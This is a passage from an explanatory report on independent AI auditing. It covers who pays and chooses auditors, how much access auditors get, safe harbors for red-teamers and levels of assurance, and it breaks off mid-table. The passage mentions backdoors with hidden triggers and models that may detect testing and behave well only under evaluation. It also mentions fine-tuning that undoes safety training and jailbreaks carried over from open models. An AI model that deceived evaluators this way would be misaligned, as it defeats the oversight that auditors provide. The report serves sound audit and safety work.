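Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market for third-party audits, though they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. The same incentive surely exists in AI, because a developer that hires its own evaluator can decline to hire it again, just as a textile plant can. The Gujarat result also suggests that choosing honest auditors is not enough, since the same audit firms behaved differently under different terms.

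The size of the effect does not apply to AI audits, and parts of the remedy may not either. Back-checks worked because two engineers sampling the same chimney should get roughly the same number, and the law had already set the limit. Two teams asked whether a model would help someone build a weapon might honestly disagree. Back-checks would suit the more mechanical parts of an AI audit, such as calculating pass rates for a hiring tool, provided the developer kept a copy of the version the auditor tested.

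The experiment also depended on a willing regulator. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the Gujarat board took part from the start and had people on the study team. The board could make plants accept an auditor they had not chosen and punish them for what the auditor found. Few authorities have such powers over AI developers.

An AI auditor who wants to please the client can do honest work on a narrow question and let the client describe it as an answer to a broad one. This is a bigger risk than the auditor reporting a false number.

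### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue's software scores job applicants from recorded video interviews and games. In 2019, a privacy group complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission, as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) recounts. The next year, HireVue hired ORCAA, led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the HireVue audit as an "extended conversation". ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, an outside researcher and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates. It arranged their concerns in a grid and agreed with HireVue on what to do about the most pressing ones. The report describes HireVue's own bias tests in some detail but includes no figures from any tests by ORCAA.

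The audit led to the discovery that the software, which set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, did so at different rates for different ethnic groups. The main reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. The report does not show whether the candidates got better or worse scores as a result.

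ORCAA acknowledged that it had examined only one use of one type of product, ready-made assessments for early-career recruits, and not the ones HireVue customises for clients. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, which was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. It had also taken HireVue's word for which fixes were complete.

HireVue published the report in January 2021. Its press release called the audited assessment "a representative use case" (HireVue, 2021), nearly the reverse of what ORCAA had written. *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog, also used the word "representative" (Zuloaga, 2021). ORCAA had concluded that "the assessments", meaning the ones it audited, "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The blog post quoted this conclusion as being about "the HireVue assessments", which sounds like all of them.

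Both announcements mentioned early-career candidates and linked to the full report, but readers often stop at the announcement. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, noted that the audit was not comprehensive but still called the case representative. A critical article that Low (2021) reposted accused HireVue of "mischaracterizing the audit".

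ORCAA seems to have been free to write what it thought, but it had much less control over how the public learned of its findings. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), a notice on ORCAA's own website, directed readers to HireVue for the report. HireVue had also chosen the auditor, and on the day it released the findings it announced that the two would keep working together. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a strict auditor would have risked losing that work. HireVue engaged another firm, DCI Consulting, for a later round of audits that began in January 2023.

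### pymetrics and Northeastern

The 2020 audit of pymetrics shows how far an auditor can protect its independence while taking the company's money. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 under a contract, and the lead researcher alone decided how to do the work. The company could see the report 30 days before publication and ask the university to remove confidential information, but could not otherwise edit it or limit its release. If the findings were bad, pymetrics could use those 30 days to start fixing the problems and have the report mention the fixes. The auditors put the contract and the budget online.

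Wilson and colleagues defend taking payment by arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people with other income could do them, and universities would be asking graduate students to work for nothing. They took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings. They also kept their test methods secret from pymetrics. According to a note in the academic paper, its co-authors from pymetrics did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

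The auditors tried and failed to get a biased model past the company's checks by feeding in manipulated data about a client's employees. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without testing it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors considered this arrangement reasonable.

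So the auditors controlled the methods and the report, but they had settled the scope with pymetrics beforehand. They agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness, and not to test combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. They did not examine whether the games predicted performance at work, or how the company checked its models after deployment. Some of these limits were reasonable, since US regulators had proposed the four-fifths rule themselves and computer scientists are not the right people to judge a psychological test. But the limits excluded the results for real applicants, where the Stanford-led team later found its evidence of adverse impact.

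Independence also doesn't guarantee that the auditor sees the right material. Wilson and colleagues assumed that pymetrics had given them representative code and data, though they did watch an employee build and release a model. The company drew the random sample of past projects. A later audit, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), similarly relied on pymetrics. It gives an opinion on the company's assertions about its own bias testing and makes the company responsible for the accuracy of the documents.

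### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having auditees pay for their own audits, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. In January 2026, they called for progress by the end of the year. In the embedded evaluations that began that autumn, the developers still picked their own evaluators.

One option is a pooled levy, in which every developer pays into a fund and someone else uses it to hire the auditors. Even a small levy could pay for a much larger auditing field. But whoever runs the fund would decide who audits and how much they can spend. If an industry body ran it, the developers would be choosing their auditors together instead of separately, and the few companies that supplied most of the money would expect a say in its decisions. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their pool themselves, so they did not learn how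 plants would behave if they had to fund it.

Insurers could pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues like this idea because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer has little reason to look for harms it wouldn't have to pay for, such as those that its policy excludes or that nobody can sue over, or for a catastrophe so large that it would go bankrupt anyway. Insurers have already asked governments to settle whether policies can exclude AI risks.

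The state could pay auditors out of taxes. Auditors would then no longer rely on the developer for money, but their budget would depend on politics, and a government that buys a company's models or wants it to beat foreign rivals is hardly neutral. Public inspectors can also do a poor job. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because state inspections seemed to have failed.

The companies that buy AI products might pay, as brands do for factory audits. Short and colleagues' results give this some support. But each customer would rather another one paid, and an employer buying a hiring tool may not want what its applicants want.

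Random assignment changes who chooses the auditor and can be combined with any of these ways of paying. It works best when auditors are interchangeable. More than 30 firms could audit the Gujarat plants, where the work was fairly standard. In frontier AI, a random draw might send an expert on biological weapons to examine a company's defences against hackers. If only three organisations were qualified, a developer could also keep on good terms with all of them. New auditors would need time to learn how the company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this is costly. But auditors become more familiar with a company over a longer term, which seemed to make the factory auditors a little less strict.

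### The case for letting developers hire

The main defence of the present model is that few people can do the work, and most of them are close to the industry. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that need auditing, and former employees cannot always sell shares in a private company at short notice. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding everyone who holds such shares would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it. They would also let someone who had recently left a developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. They acknowledge that a subcontractor might then do the real work while the lead auditor leads in name only, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

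Wilson and colleagues were right that unpaid auditing would exclude many capable people, and it seems fair that a company selling a risky product should pay to have it checked. A developer may also be more open with auditors it knows and trusts.

But a client that chooses its own auditor may choose a cheap one. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that thorough work on fairness costs hiring-software companies more, and says they probably don't usually do it without oversight or the threat of lawsuits. They would probably shop for audits the same way. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

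The shortage of experts is a good reason to let people with industry ties take part in audits, and fairness is a good reason to charge developers for the audits. Both are possible without letting developers choose their auditors. An outside body could choose from the same small group of experts and bill the developer, if it had the power to make developers accept its choice.

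## What auditors are allowed to see

Even an auditor that the developer cannot choose or dismiss may miss a serious problem, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Some auditors can only use the model as a customer would, while others can examine its internal workings, read the company's records or question its staff.

### Inside the model and around it

Software testers distinguish three degrees of access to a system. With black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, for example by submitting a CV and reading its score. With white-box access, the auditor can examine and alter everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing some activations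 or the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word.

Seeing the probabilities helps with rare failures. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of ever seeing it. An auditor with the probabilities can multiply together those of the answer's successive words and get the figure directly. (This works for one exact wording, and the model could give the same advice in many others.)

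*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built the model and how people use it, such as source code, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors see how the company divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff.

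| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the hiring tool score the same CV lower under a woman's name? | Would some input that nobody tried make it fail? |
| Grey-box, with probabilities only | How likely is the model to give a particular answer that it rarely gives? | Would a little more training bring back an ability that the developer suppressed? |
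| White-box | Does that ability come back after more training? | Did the company know about it before release? |
| Training records | Did the model see the test questions during training? | How will it behave in situations unlike its training? |
| Staff interviews | Why did the team drop a planned test? | What would the test have found? |
| Incident logs | How many known failures got past the filters last month? | How many failures did nobody notice? |
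| Records of internal decisions | Which results had managers seen when they approved the release? | Were those results correct? |

People use these labels inconsistently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count some kinds of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning only in white-box access or something very close to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. Two "grey-box" audits might therefore have no evidence in common, so an audit report should list what the auditor received.

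### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, so, as with red-teaming, finding no flaws is weak evidence that there are none. For instance, a model might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying flaw.

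Another argument for letting auditors see a model's internals is that it gives them better ways to search for failures. To fool an image classifier, they can use the gradient to work out how to adjust each pixel, while a black-box tester would have to try changes more or less blindly. Text is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but researchers have found workarounds. They developed several of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. This is good evidence for white-box methods, though it also means that black-box auditors can get some of the same benefit by using attacks developed on open models.

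Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Experiments have shown that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training.

Casper and colleagues also think that looking inside a model can provide some evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can train a classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a classifier may fail to find information that is there. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect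 and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

The company's records help an auditor decide what to test. If they show that the people who gave feedback during training came mostly from one group, the auditor knows which biases to look for. Researchers who examined public training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse images that others had overlooked. Records also show whether a flaw came from chance or from someone's decision.

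Two further premises are that developers can give deeper access without serious leaks, and that they won't do so unless the law makes them, since a deep audit could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. As of early 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box, and Casper and colleagues worried that regulators would adopt this as the norm.

The paper's conclusions are milder than its title. Auditors should disclose what access they had, and an audit that aims at more scrutiny needs more access. Even full access does not guarantee a good audit. (Three of the 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access.)

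Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audited HireVue, disagreed in a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine*. She argued that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find out why. In her view, if a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its reasoning doesn't matter. She also denied that black-box auditors must guess at inputs. She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people.

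O'Neil is largely right about hiring tools. The groups that might suffer discrimination are known, and a record exists of how the tool scored them. But the company has to hand over that record, or a regulator has to demand it, because a member of the public can't get it by querying the tool. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, O'Neil therefore has more than black-box access. Her method is also much less useful for a new general-purpose model, which has no history before release and whose worst possible failure may not have happened yet.

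*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because testing a system shows how it behaves. An auditor who read every document but never ran the model would know only what its developers believed about it. Deeper access therefore works best as an addition to ordinary testing.

Later research has mostly supported Casper and colleagues on general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite 2025 experiments in which attacks on a model's internals exposed dangerous abilities that prompt-based testing had missed entirely. Some of this work used models with public weights because outsiders could access them. The research does not show how often deeper access would have changed the conclusion of a real pre-release test.

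Another reason for deeper access is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who sees only a model's answers cannot tell whether it is honest or behaves well only during tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that transcripts of the developer's own tests could help auditors tell the difference.

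### What developers stand to lose

One objection to giving auditors a model's weights is that a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The usual reply is that auditors don't need a copy, because the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run tests there.

This helps a great deal, but information can leak in other ways. Researchers showed in 2024 that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and architecture. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights would be fairly harmless to share, while some combinations of weights and activations might let an outsider reconstruct much more. They therefore suggest letting developers object to a particular request and have someone rule on it.

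Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor can't forget them. A firm that examines several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues answer that developers already hire researchers from one another, so their own employees may be the greater risk. That is plausible, but auditors would still add to the risk from employees. Some of what auditors learn, such as which prompts get past a safety filter, would also be useful to criminals.

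Deeper access also takes staff time. Someone at the company has to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise the visitors, and the people who can do this are usually busy. Longer tests may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer appoint one person to manage the work, and that everyone use common standards to shorten negotiations. They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh these drawbacks, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This doesn't follow, since companies have mostly volunteered for shallow assessments.

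The risk of theft is a strong reason not to give auditors a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to deny them supervised access on the developer's own machines.

### Secure ways to give access

In the simplest arrangement, auditors work on the developer's computers in a room at its offices and leave without copying anything. Other industries do this routinely, with escorts and background checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. The nearest equivalents in frontier AI are the embedded evaluators who began work in autumn 2026.

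A developer could limit the risk further by showing its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend adopting this practice from other fields. But the rest of the team, and anyone who reads the report, must then trust the few who saw the evidence. It would help if those few included someone who can spot technical mistakes.

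Auditors can also work through software that runs their instructions on the developer's servers and returns only the results. OpenAI has long offered a simple commercial version, letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without receiving its weights. Auditors would need something more flexible, and in 2024 Casper and colleagues considered its design an open research problem.

Under one proposed scheme, auditors get full access to a mock model with mock data. They write and correct their tests there, then submit them to be run on the real model and data. Auditors could query training data in a similar way. An auditor might ask how many documents discuss a certain pathogen and receive a number without seeing the documents. The developer would have to limit such questions, because enough narrow ones could reveal the text piece by piece.

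In all these schemes, the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the test on the right model. Two technologies might remove the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run an agreed program on data without revealing the data, even to the computer's operator. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. Charnock and colleagues judge that these tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

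Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read material too sensitive for the auditors and summarise it for them. The idea is among the newer and less tested ones. An auditor would need good reason to trust the summary, particularly if the developer supplied the summarising model, because the developer would then in effect be describing its own records.

Secure access is more established for data about users than for models. The University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary, giving researchers access to data about users of Meta's social networks. EU law now lets regulators require a secure computing environment when researchers study a large platform's private data.

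### Terms for invited testers

Developers usually give outside testers access under individual contracts, which the public rarely sees. Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from reports that developers and testers publish.

These reports show that testers often get very little time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. They can run tests they already have, but they lack time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Longer testing causes delay, and the developer may meanwhile keep changing the model and release something quite different from what the testers saw.

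The version of the model matters as much as the time. Some testers receive a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the released version declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it may be unable to, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. Testing the helpful-only version can show which is true, and so gives a better idea of what a user could extract by getting past the safeguards. To check whether the safeguards work, testers also need the finished product, preferably with the option to switch its input and output filters on and off. When a developer reports only the results with safeguards on, the model may look safer than it is.

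Access improved somewhat in 2025, when some evaluators got more time and could read a model's written-out reasoning, but they could still do little to check what the developer told them. In one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than no disclosure, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Developers could also share their test methods and sample sizes, or the full reports and transcripts.

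Contracts also determine who may see and change the findings. A developer can fairly ask to check a draft for factual errors and for details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would give developers a set opportunity to correct errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. They would also allow a redacted public version if the board, and sometimes a regulator, received the full report. The pymetrics contract shows that a company and its auditor can agree on such terms and publish them.

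Individual experts get weaker terms than organisations do. OpenAI runs a network of outside red-teamers and selects its members from applicants. They may find real flaws, but OpenAI decides what they test. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI commissions each engagement and chooses who works on it, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

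Existing standards leave developers plenty of room to decide how much access to give. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to three levels of access. On their reading, black-box access with minimal information counts as best practice, and might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. A large jump in ability would warrant grey-box access and much fuller information, and white-box access would suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The code does not oblige developers to accept this interpretation. The voluntary AEF-1 standard calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever is being tested, which is sensible but leaves the parties to argue about what is sufficient.

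### Testing without permission

Most people who test an AI product have no agreement with its developer beyond the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited much of the work needed to find safety flaws, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Companies wrote these rules to deter malicious users, but a researcher who breaks them may lose the account they need for other research, without explanation or appeal.

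Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he reported what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

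The paper also describes researchers who, out of caution, choose milder flaws to study or share their findings with only a few colleagues. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and people they know, so it can't show how common such caution is. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

Models with public weights avoid part of the problem. Anyone can download one and test it on their own computer, with white-box access and no risk of having an account suspended. For this reason, much of the early outside research used Meta's Llama models. But the weights don't come with the training data or the company's records, and the results may not apply to a closed product.

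A researcher in the United States may also face a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. Lawyers disagree about how far these laws cover tricking a chatbot with a prompt, but the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to stop a graduate student. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

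In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the computer-fraud law. This doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which connects businesses with independent security researchers, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research either. For example, a test of whether a model gives racist advice isn't obviously about security.

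#### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or taking their data. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend such researchers, and would reinstate those it had suspended by mistake.

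Criminals could call themselves researchers, so the proposal makes protection depend on a person's conduct. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose the protection, and someone claiming it might have to justify their actions in court. For the same reason, Longpre and colleagues don't want the company to be the only judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time.

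Companies find it harder to tell researchers from attackers when they have to decide quickly whether to block an account. The paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal afterwards. Advance approval would work badly if companies chose only friendly partners. A company's promise also can't protect researchers from criminal charges, because it doesn't bind prosecutors.

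According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection at the time. OpenAI did extend its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, though the exact scope was unclear.

HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI researchers in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If an employer adopts it for a hiring tool built on another firm's model, a researcher who tests the tool may still break the other firm's terms.

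#### Reporting a flaw

Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had no common understanding of whether to warn a company before publishing, or how much detail to publish. Security researchers have had conventions on both for years, and Anthropic's disclosure policy follows them fairly closely. According to CyberScoop, the policy asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and not to disclose it without notifying the company. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

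These rules suit AI less well than they suit website security. One demonstration can prove a security flaw in a website, but measuring how often a model discriminates takes thousands of queries. A flaw in one model may also affect its competitors. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected.

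### Researchers' rights under EU law

A safe harbor protects people who test what they can already reach, but does not make a company open its records. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deborah Raji suggested that the US Federal Trade Commission could share its access to company data with certified outside auditors. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides similar access for researchers. It applies to online platforms and search engines the European Commission has designated as "very large", which generally means at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month.

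The article creates two rights, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the service, in real time where technically possible. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. "Vetted" researchers can also request private data. They must belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. Both rights cover only research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

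To get private data, a researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision, normally within 80 working days. If that regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request that specifies how the researcher will get the data, which may be by direct transfer or in a secure computing environment. The platform can ask for changes, for example because the data doesn't exist. Trade secrets don't automatically justify a refusal, but the regulator may require stricter security to protect them. This seems better than leaving the decision to the company.

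Applications for private data opened on 29 October 2025, so experience is still limited. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. Even the simpler right to public data has taken years to enforce. The Commission made a preliminary finding in July 2024 that X was failing to provide such data, and made similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher access duties, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

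Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the duties extend to conversations that involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

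They also suggest, for example, that researchers could use the new access to investigate whether ChatGPT is taking readers away from news sites. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate the same question about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The right to public data will probably be less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. Article 40 gives no access to an unreleased model, or to a hiring tool whose vendor is too small for the Commission to designate.

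## How much confidence an audit can support

Even an auditor with generous access checks only part of what matters and takes the rest on trust. Readers need to know how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust, because a conclusion reached in three weeks by relying on the company's own account can be worded the same way as one reached after a year of independent checking.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

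Accountants express how much confidence their work supports by stating a level of assurance. Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor who offers "reasonable" assurance gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion directly, for example that a vendor has reported the pass rates of men and women correctly. An auditor who offers "limited" assurance does less, often little more than asking questions and looking for inconsistent figures, and reports finding nothing to suggest the rates were wrong. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, since auditors work from samples and people can forge records.

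"Nothing came to light" can follow a long search or a short one, so it is easy to read too much into it. The assurance level measures how confident the auditor is, not how safe the system is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Four levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to frontier developers. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from limited assurance to a "very high" level, which they borrowed from arms control because auditing has no equivalent. The table outlines the levels and gives their January 2026 judgments of readiness. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

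| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, past incidents, records of decisions and computing use | Repeating some of the company's own tests, longer red-teaming, interviews across departments, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
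| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any record, system or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, a search for undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all hardware; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, dismantling sample hardware to look for tampering, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

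By their very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The lower levels can catch mistakes but seldom deliberate deception. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. The audit can reveal a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents that should support it, but not a model the company never mentioned. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can notice that staff skipped a required check or published only the favourable test results. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that nobody is hiding anything. The auditor has a good chance of discovering concealment only at AAL-3, and even then a company that could corrupt the monitoring equipment might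 avoid detection. AAL-4 is for situations where the two sides deeply distrust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

AAL-1 is clearly feasible now. AAL-2 is probably feasible at a company that wants it. The embedded evaluations that began in autumn 2026 may provide some of the staff access and internal records that AAL-2 requires, but whether they reach that level depends on what the evaluators can check for themselves. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and the dates they suggested for both have not arrived yet. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

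The levels are a useful shorthand, but they are based on reasoning and other industries' experience, and nobody has measured what share of problems an audit at each level would find. Each level also combines several things that can vary separately. An auditor might get a model's full weights for three weeks but no interviews, which would be deeper than AAL-2 in one respect and shallower than AAL-1 in another. The report on such an audit would need to describe the work as well as name a level. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit.

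### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An auditor can be right about the system they examined and still leave readers with a false idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer runs many others, including research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship chatbot may be well controlled while a riskier model runs in a customer's own data centre.

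Configuration drift can mislead an auditor even when the model's weights stay the same. The developer may rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, loosen a filter, connect a new tool, or send some users' questions to a different model. The auditor may also have tested a trial set-up that never matched the one customers use.

Components that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when a program has the model work through a long series of steps with outside tools. Similarly, if an employer uses two screening tools in succession and an auditor tests each one separately, both can pass the four-fifths rule even though the combined hiring process fails it.

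| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 50 of 100 pass | 42 of 100 pass | 0.84 |
| Second tool | 20 of 50 pass | 14 of 42 pass | 0.83 |
| Both tools together | 20 of 100 pass | 14 of 100 pass | 0.70 |

Each tool passes the rule, but the hiring process as a whole fails it. Conversely, good controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

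Finally, a company may protect its public product well but its internal systems badly. It might impose strict identity checks and usage limits on customers while the servers that store the model's weights are easier to break into. A stolen copy would lack the safeguards the auditor had approved. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

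Some conclude that auditors should examine whole companies. That makes sense for someone worried about a developer's overall risk, but an employer choosing a hiring tool has little reason to care about the vendor's other products. Most audits will cover less than a whole company, so auditors should at least list their assumptions about the parts they did not examine.

### What a clean test record shows

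Statistics also limit what an auditor can conclude about a single system. Suppose an auditor gives a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses all of them. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing so. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%.

If a system fails independently with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect.

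The table shows how many trials an auditor needs for various failure rates. The last column assumes that a person spends one minute judging each answer in a clean run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time to judge a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
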